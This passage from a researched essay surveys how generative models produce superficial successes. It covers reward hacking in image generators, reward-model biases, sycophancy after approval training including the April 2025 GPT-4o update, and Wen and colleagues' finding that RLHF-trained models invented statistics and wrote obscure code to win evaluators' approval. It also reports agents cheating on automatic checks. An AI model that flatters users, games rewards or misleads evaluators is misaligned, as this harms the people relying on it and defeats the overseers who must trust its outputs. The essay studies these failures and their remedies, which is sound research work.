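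These are errors of imitation. The generator fails to capture something about its examples and produces what is common instead. The static that AlexNet classified as a starfish came from a different process, a search for high scores that moved away from anything common. Both processes can produce superficial instances, and we may not be able to tell from one bad output which was responsible. But better examples and a closer fit should reduce errors of imitation, while searching harder for a high score can make the other kind of failure worse.

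Hyperrealistic faces fit the first description better, since they are odd mainly in being too average. Selection may also have contributed, because Nightingale and Farid had removed faces with obvious flaws. People who post generated faces online presumably do the same, which favours images whose remaining faults are hard to notice.

Video generation is starting to use optimisation as well as imitation. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues achieved the score of 62.6 by using a second model's estimates of physical plausibility to steer a generator. On this test at least, adding some optimisation brought the videos closer to real events. But Rädsch and colleagues point out that developers now use Physics-IQ as a target, so faults in the test can influence which designs look successful. For example, Wan 2.2 led the original ranking but lost the most when Rädsch's team removed the irrelevant movement.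 Testing the same systems on film of entirely different experiments would help show whether they had improved at physics or only at the test.

### Defining a word and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with text. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about its answer, it said the words didn't rhyme.

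Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a single question can expose it. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still pass the keystone, which they call *potemkin understanding*. This is the counting argument from *Magical Categories* applied to exams, which work only if the learner shares our inductive bias.

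The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write one of its own and edit others. The "potemkin rate", a measure of failure on these tasks, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two.

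The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. The rates for writing and editing were not doubled, so 0.40 means wrong 40 per cent of the time. Requiring a model to classify some examples correctly, as well as define the concept, improved its later performance only modestly.

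A second experiment asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Newer training may have fixed much of the inconsistency. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong even though it contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time.

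The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison group. The claim that people who can define a concept can also use it is plausible for rhyme, but less so for game theory, where students often memorise a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make, and the rhyming example is convincing. But that mistake may have a narrower cause. Tokens carry little information about how words sound, so GPT-4o could have the right concept of rhyme and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme.

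A third, automated test has a similar problem. Each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and then graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on potemkins, because a model can also overlook its own mistakes. But calling it a lower bound assumes that every slip is a misunderstanding of the concept. A model that tried to write a wrong answer and accidentally wrote a correct one would count as failing even if it then graded the answer correctly.

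All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't infer from its rates how often the models of late 2026 do this. We also can't infer how much of the problem comes from imitation, because developers had also trained these models on human approval or on tasks with checkable answers. To repeat the study fairly, researchers would need to give current models and people the same new questions. If the models still defined concepts better than people but applied them worse, the central claim would be much stronger.

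### The same picture from different networks

Networks that produce identical outputs can work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at every position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred some of these networks, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures.

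The two kinds of network drew nearly the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, parts of the calculation matched parts of the picture, and changing a single connection could open or close the skull's mouth. In the trained network, similar changes warped the whole image in ways that didn't correspond to any feature of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured and entangled*, because the network handles one feature in several unrelated places and mixes separate features together.

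The two networks' skulls look the same. The difference between the networks would matter if someone wanted a new picture, such as the same skull with its mouth open, because only one network has anything like a mouth to adjust. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be fractured too, which could make it harder for them to generalise and keep learning, but this is still a hypothesis. Each network in their comparison had to draw only one picture, so representing a mouth in a way that also worked for other skulls would not have helped. Reusing parts would help a model trained on millions of pictures much more.

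## What happens when generators are trained to win approval?

Developers rarely release a generator that only imitates. A language model trained on web pages may follow a question with more questions, because web pages often do. Developers therefore add a stage that trains the generator to win people's approval. This stage is the closest thing in current practice to Hibbard's 2001 plan.

### From comparisons to rewards

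The reward model learns to predict people's choices between two outputs for the same request. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which r is an output's score:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if A leads by three points, 95 per cent. Engineers then adjust the generator to maximise

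average score − β × KL divergence from the original generator

where β sets the penalty for moving away. If this fully succeeds, it multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 0.5, an output that leads another by one point becomes about 7.4 times as common, relative to the other, as it was before.

This training can go wrong in two ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three judgements of an answer: what experts with unlimited time would decide, what ordinary evaluators decide in a hurry, and what the reward model predicts those evaluators will decide. In *misprediction*, the reward model is wrong about the evaluators, and the generator learns to make things that people reject on sight. In *mistaken approval*, the evaluators themselves are wrong,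 and the generator learns to make things that people accept but would reject if they knew more. A more accurate reward model reduces misprediction but not mistaken approval, which it could make worse because it also predicts the evaluators' mistakes more accurately.

### Pictures with high scores

Misprediction is easiest to see in pictures, where people can often spot the fault at a glance. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. One, HPS, predicts which pictures people will prefer. Another, GDino, uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present. A third, ORM, uses a model trained to judge whether a picture matches the request.

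Each reward improved its own measure and closely related ones, while other measures got worse. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and garish colours, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps. Training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Every reward also led to broken objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

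Combining HPS with GDino made training steadier, but the colours were still garish and the objects still malformed. A combination can correct a fault only if at least one of its rewards penalises that fault. To test whether these rewards did, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible faults. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. GDino scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, presumably because a detector can find a handbag even if its handle is disconnected.

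As a remedy, they ask a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and use the probability of "no" as an extra reward, called ArtifactReward. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using only about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of pictures from the small and large versions of Janus-Pro (about one and seven billion parameters).

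| Rewards used in training | Realism, small | Beauty, small | Realism, large | Beauty, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Even a faulty reward made the small generator's pictures more realistic, perhaps because they had so much room to improve. The large generator's pictures were more realistic to begin with, and training with HPS alone made them prettier but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed that loss of realism but made the pictures somewhat less pretty. Another model produced all of these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

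In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how often four reward models agreed with human choices between pictures. CLIP, the caption-matching model, agreed 60.3 per cent of the time, HPS 72.9 per cent, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88 per cent. Ba's group had developed ICT and one of the two test collections, which may have favoured ICT.

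In the first 200 steps of training a generator on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 3.4 per cent and the HP score barely moved. By step 400, CLIP was up by 7.3 per cent and HP was down by 4.4 per cent. Stopping at step 200 would have kept about half of the gain in CLIP and avoided almost all of the fall in HP.

Ba and colleagues think part of the trouble is pushing every request towards the same target, when some requests allow much higher scores than others. For each request, their method finds the best combinations of scores the generator can already reach and pulls weaker pictures towards those. A second model checks for early signs of damage, removes the reward responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. But only 17 per cent of the pictures beat the baseline on all four scores at once, so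 most still involved some trade-off.

A search can exploit a reward even if the generator never changes. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) kept the image generator FLUX fixed and searched for the starting noise that led to the picture with the highest aesthetic score. Over 500 steps, that score rose while two scores not used in the search, HPSv2 and ImageReward, steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like faults.

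They then added a penalty for noise that did not look random. It measures the average and spread of the numbers and any patterns in them, since a checkerboard can have the right average and spread without looking random. With this penalty, the aesthetic score rose further, and the pictures also did better on the two held-out scores. The penalty works by keeping the search among typical inputs, which the generator has learned to turn into convincing pictures. But the held-out scores are proxies too, so a fault that affects none of the three scores would have gone undetected.

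### What reward models for text reward

Reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. Researchers found that bias by suspecting it and checking. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated the search by having a language model describe possible biases in plain language and refine them over several rounds. The method rediscovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

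Redundant spacing is almost certainly misprediction, since people are unlikely to want it. Invented content could be either kind of failure, because an evaluator who doesn't check a made-up fact may like the answer better for including it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) isolates misprediction by counting a feature as a possible bias only when the reward model's choice differs from a person's and editing the feature changes the score as expected. So it can't detect a mistake that the reward model and the evaluators share.

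Engineers can sometimes correct a known bias without retraining the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on the style of particular language models. Their correction adjusts the reward model's internal activity using a few labelled examples. It reduced the simpler biases without making the reward model worse overall, but other biases were hard to correct this way. Such methods usually require somebody to name the bias in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to ease this limitation by working out which features from a predefined list matter most for each new dataset.

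In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to describe everything a reward model rewards, instead of looking for one fault at a time. They trained a language model to write marking guides, which a second model used to choose between pairs of answers. A guide earned more reward the more closely these choices matched the reward model's. The best guides therefore approximate the reward model's criteria in readable form.

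They did this for two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The guides for ordinary users rewarded concrete results such as code or lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. They also rewarded a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and penalised excessive caution. The guides for experts penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, and favoured short, direct answers. The two groups had seen different requests and answers, so the contrast does not reflect taste alone. The guides are also incomplete, since those for ordinary users matched the reward model on only about 76 per cent of new pairs.

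A third reward model, trained on judgements of how web pages looked, scored an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer one. The evaluators had compared appearances, so the model may have predicted their choices accurately, but anyone who tried to use the page would have judged it differently.

### Sycophancy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Telling people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release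 checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

Approval training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree, even when the reward model predicts people's choices correctly. Suppose evaluators choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects him 62 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is only half a point higher. If the original generator agreed with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, the trained generator will agree with them 76 per cent of the time when β is 0.25, and more than 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

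Real training is messier, but the evidence supports the same conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after this training, possibly because the comparisons favour agreeable answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which evaluators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. That seems right if the same people make more of the same comparisons, but it is too pessimistic about using different judges, given how differently OpenAI's experts and ordinary users seem to have chosen.

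People may prefer a model that agrees with them even when its agreement harms them. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that relied on those ratings would conclude that the model was improving.

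### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval could lead people to approve incorrect outputs without anyone intending it. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

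Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that students tended to write.

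| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the reward from similar answers, evaluators got 58.5 per cent of their verdicts wrong after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

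Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, for example by inventing statistics. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's clearer program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

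These results show that approval training can have this effect, but not how often it does in current products. The models had about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time. The programming reward was also unusually easy to satisfy without solving the problem. Checking programs against more and harder tests would make this shortcut much less effective.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness is the most direct remedy for mistaken approval when a program can check the result, and DeepSeek relied on it when training on mathematics problems. Some agents have since learned to cheat on such checks as well.

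For questions without an automatic check, researchers can help the judges instead. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same collection that Wen's team used, whereas Wen's evaluators heard only one side. Human judges who could not read the passage were right 88 per cent of the time after following a debate, compared with 60 per cent with no help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's misleading arguments.

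A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on Wen's models. Those models may have had no internal sign of deception, since they had only been rewarded for whatever people tended to accept.

### The same joke for everybody

Each of a model's answers can deserve approval on its own even when the answers as a group are too alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that approval training reduces variety because people like text that feels familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that evaluators had rated as equally correct and measured how typical each answer was, using two large language models trained only to predict text. Evaluators rated the more typical answers as more helpful.

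In their model, the reward equals the answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. When several answers are equally good, training raises each one's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a model originally tells one joke three times as often as another that is just as funny. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, so the trained model will tell the first joke 3^6, or 729, times as often as the second. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because people do slightly prefer the familiar joke and don't see that everyone else is getting it too.

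The loss of variety can be severe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were told to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. Like GPT-4o with its rhyme scheme, these models could describe what was wanted but could not do it.

How much of this comes from approval training is less certain. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributed it to training on comparisons, after which the answers to 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA all had the same meaning. That may not be a fault, because many of those questions have one right answer. The paper also cites work that traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data, which would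 make the habit an error of imitation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some families of models lose most of their variety while copying examples and others lose it during training on comparisons. It also reports that some models are more varied than the human data they should match.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The user asks for, say, five jokes instead of one, each with its probability. This increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and raised human ratings by 25.7 per cent, with no loss of factual accuracy. It recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before approval training, which means that much of that variety had survived the training.

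### Has it made models more useful?

The best defence of training models to win approval is that people prefer the results. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained first on example answers and then on human comparisons of answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion.

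These comparisons measure preference, which is what the training aimed at, so they can't rule out mistaken approval. OpenAI also published measures of accuracy, averaged over models of different sizes.

| | GPT-3 | After copying example answers | After approval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness score on TruthfulQA | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Rate of invented content | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

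Approval training nearly doubled the truthfulness score, a gain that copying examples had not produced. The final model made things up less often than GPT-3, but it did so 17 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent after the previous stage. Evaluators who preferred the final model overall were therefore choosing a more useful assistant despite this increase.

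## Do language models grasp human values or only their surface?

Assistants trained to win approval usually give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Given the burning building from Yudkowsky's outcome pump story, a language model will answer that the mother should come out alive and unhurt. Since 2023, people have debated whether such answers weaken the smiling-faces argument.

### Barnett's argument

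In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, should make the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) more optimistic. Many readers thought he was claiming that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. He said repeatedly that he did not mean this and that MIRI had never believed it.

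Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called the *value identification problem*. To solve it, engineers need an explicit measure of how good or bad an outcome is that they can use as a target. An AI that understands values doesn't automatically provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett thought its judgments about outcomes were close to an average person's. He expected later models to be good enough for engineers to use their answers as a "human value function". Making a powerful AI care about that function would remain a separate problem.

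Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares, who worked at MIRI, to show that MIRI had expected the first problem to be hard too. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values from people, because nobody can write them all down.

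He also thought average human judgement was a fair standard. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the judgements that the man outside the building would make himself, and an ordinary human brain already contains those.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something that complicated into an AI's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They would be useful parts, but the lack of them isn't what stops anyone from building one. Barnett answered that this rebutted a claim he hadn't made.

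The ball-bearing comparison misses part of Barnett's point, because engineers can use GPT-4's answers but not knowledge hidden inside a model. One participant summarised Barnett's position as a short instruction for a machine, "ask the language model what is good". Another objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, yet nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A third replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. That answers the practical objection, but a powerful system might mislead the model as easily as it could mislead the stranger.

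Soares's reply bears most directly on the smiling faces. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that stay good when something powerful optimises for them, rather than working out what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Ordinary people can't supply such concepts directly either, so matching an average person would not be enough. Careful people might supply them indirectly, by telling the machine to work out what they would want on reflection. But if the machine consulted a language model's picture of people instead, small errors about how people reflect could lead to a very different future.

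Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but models could not by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected it not to invent an indirect approach like his. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability in question. It is also a poor way to settle the dispute, since hardly any people would invent such an approach either.

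Another participant pointed out that as a model learns more about the world, all goals, including bad ones, become easier to specify in terms of what it knows. So training still has to favour the intended goal over others that fit the same training. This is the problem of inductive bias again, applied to goals instead of categories.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader of the debate noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value and what they would do, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant what people would conclude after long reflection. Yudkowsky calls one version of this *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The reader thought that GPT-4, like any ordinary person, could already supply values in the first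 sense, but that supplying them in the second would take new moral ideas and might be as hard as making scientific discoveries unaided. The reader also doubted that the second sense was coherent.

In 1750, a model that accurately reflected common opinion in many countries would have rated slavery as acceptable. It would have captured people's values in the first sense but, most of us would now say, not in the second.

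Barnett replied that limited tasks don't require values in the second sense. MIRI itself had recommended building AI systems for limited tasks first, and had said that even describing a task like "cure cancer" without harmful side effects would be difficult. He thought GPT-4's ability to work out what people mean was real progress on that problem. His reply is reasonable, because knowing that a cure shouldn't kill the patients doesn't require any moral discovery.

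There is also a middle sense of grasping human values, which is knowing what people would approve of if they knew the facts. This sense matters for most superficial instances. The evaluators who accepted invented statistics in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have rejected them, without any change in their values, if someone had told them the truth. A model that only predicts what people approve of doesn't grasp human values in this sense, even if nobody expects it to make moral progress.

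### What did the smiling-faces argument predict?

People also disagree about what Yudkowsky thought would go wrong with Hibbard's recogniser. Some read him as predicting that it would fail to learn what people meant, while others think he predicted a machine that would know exactly what people meant and pursue smiles anyway. One defender of the second reading said he had been explaining it about once a fortnight for a decade.

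A passage in *Magical Categories* supports the first reading. Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem is "one of communication", rather than, as novices think, forcing an AI to do what you want instead of what it wants. People have to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good", and no training data they can give the AI "during its childhood" will fully settle them. On this account, the AI pursues the wrong thing because people failed to convey the right one. The defender of the second reading accepted this as good evidence against him, and suggested that the emphasis might have changed between 2008 and 2013.

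The two readings are compatible if the recogniser learns the wrong category early and the machine only later understands what people meant. The argument therefore depends on that understanding coming too late to shape the machine's goals.

In his 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky rejected the reading that the story is about an AI that mispredicts what people want. It can't be, because the outcome pump in the story has no mind. He said the essay was about how much information has to get into whatever steers the outcome. The amount might be anywhere from a hundred to a billion bits, or yes-or-no answers. He used 13,333 as an example and allowed that getting them in might be as easy as having people type the answers.

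He is right about that essay, but the note doesn't settle what he meant a year later in *Magical Categories*, where the example is a machine that learns a category from pictures. The amount of information also can't be the main obstacle, because his figure of 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters of ordinary text, or less than a page. The difficulty must be in choosing the right bits and getting the machine to act on them.

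A commenter under the note drew the more hopeful conclusion from language models. The old worry was that an AI must understand human values before it can care about them, but would already be dangerous by the time it understood them. The commenter argued that understanding has come first, so people can now use it when they shape a model's goals, but admitted that a model might reach the same training target by deception. Learning how models behave when they know what somebody meant requires separate evidence about their conduct.

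### Right answers and good reasons

A model may give acceptable moral advice and still be only a superficial imitation of a good adviser. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If one doctor recommends an operation because the patient needs it and another recommends it for a reason unrelated to the patient's health, both may be right in that case, but only the first is likely to keep making good recommendations.

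The authors think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. UAB, one co-author's American university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants.

Most tests measure something closer to performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluators mainly check whether models match human judgements. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish two tasks that such tests tend not to separate. The first is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that someone from population π will give judgement j on question q. The second is to apply a moral theory to the question and reach a judgement with a valid justification. An opinion pollster could do the first very well without being able to do the second. You can't predict what someone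 will conclude just from knowing that they care about harm, since a utilitarian adds up everybody's harms while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means.

### Knowing what matters

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a test of moral reasoning that comes closer to measuring competence. Philosophers wrote a marking guide for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing points that a good analysis should cover. A language model then judges which points an answer includes. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

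Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written marking guides while the models had written essays. They asked seven models to write guides for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same judge check how much of the philosophers' guides appeared in the models' guides. The scores give more weight to more important points.

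| Model | Share of the philosophers' guide covered by the model's guide | Score for the model's own essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models evidently know most of what philosophers consider relevant to these dilemmas. But the smallest, with three billion parameters, did almost as well as the largest, which suggests the task is easy. A guide can score well by including points that fit nearly any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. Scoring each guide against the wrong dilemma would show how much this helps. The smaller models were also much better at listing what an analysis should contain than at writing one. This resembles potemkin understanding, though a good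 essay needn't mention everything on the list.

The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models on another 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' guides and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from advice about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 and 917 points.

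Zhu and Lazar blame the low essay scores partly on the philosophers' marking guides, some of which bundled several demands into one point. GPT-5.4 rewrote points it classed as too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. They changed 44 per cent of the points, and the average essay score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of the original points were probably too strict, but essays will always score higher against looser points, and language models did the rewriting, reviewing and marking. Nobody had marked essays by people in the same way, so Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that even a score of 60 per cent could be better or worse than a human's.

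Some moral knowledge appears before any approval training. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three models with about one to seven billion parameters, trained only to predict text. For each of six moral concerns (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), Reblitz-Richardson trained a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to tell sentences about that concern from neutral ones. All six probes worked almost perfectly at their best, although each test used only eight pairs of sentences.

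Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the smallest model, the moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral features such as tense and topic. The model therefore seems to represent the moral concerns as different but related. This pattern formed within the first 5,000 steps of training.

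The figure depends on how researchers set up the comparison. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral features with a shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own, their similarity rose to 0.53. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study doesn't control for this, so the common element might be emotion. The six directions did not show the grouping psychologists predict, in which care, fairness and liberty protect individuals while the others bind groups together. But there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so the test could not have given a statistically significant result.

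The same study looked at dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. The two concerns' directions accounted for about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself. That conclusion is too strong, because the remaining 88 per cent could reflect anything that distinguishes those sentences from neutral ones.

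### Do the judgements stay the same?

If someone weighs moral wrongs against one another, their choices should mostly fit a ranking. A person who thinks betrayal is worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than unfairness, should not also think unfairness worse than betrayal. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this property, called *transitivity*. They formed all 21 pairs from seven kinds of wrongdoing and asked each model which wrong in each pair was worse. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

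In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets met a stricter test, which required the model to follow a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair. Thirteen sets passed a third test, which allowed a model to draw on several rankings, as a person who sees merit in different moral views might.

The first result is better than it looks, because the models' choices were far from random. There are 2^21 ways to choose one item from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random choices would pass about once in 416 tries. A model can also fail because a single choice leans 51 to 49 the wrong way.

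But swapping the order of the situations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. A tendency to choose whichever situation came first could explain some of this. It could even produce a perfect ranking if the pairs always listed the wrongs in the same sequence, so passing the test doesn't show that moral considerations produced the choices. People show order effects too, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether theirs or the models' are larger.

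When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same orderly ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this ranking an artefact because the averages matched none of the individual sets. That may be too harsh, since averaging can also reveal a real tendency by cancelling out the effect of order. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the ranking may partly reflect the examples. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so it is unclear whether reasoning would make them more consistent.

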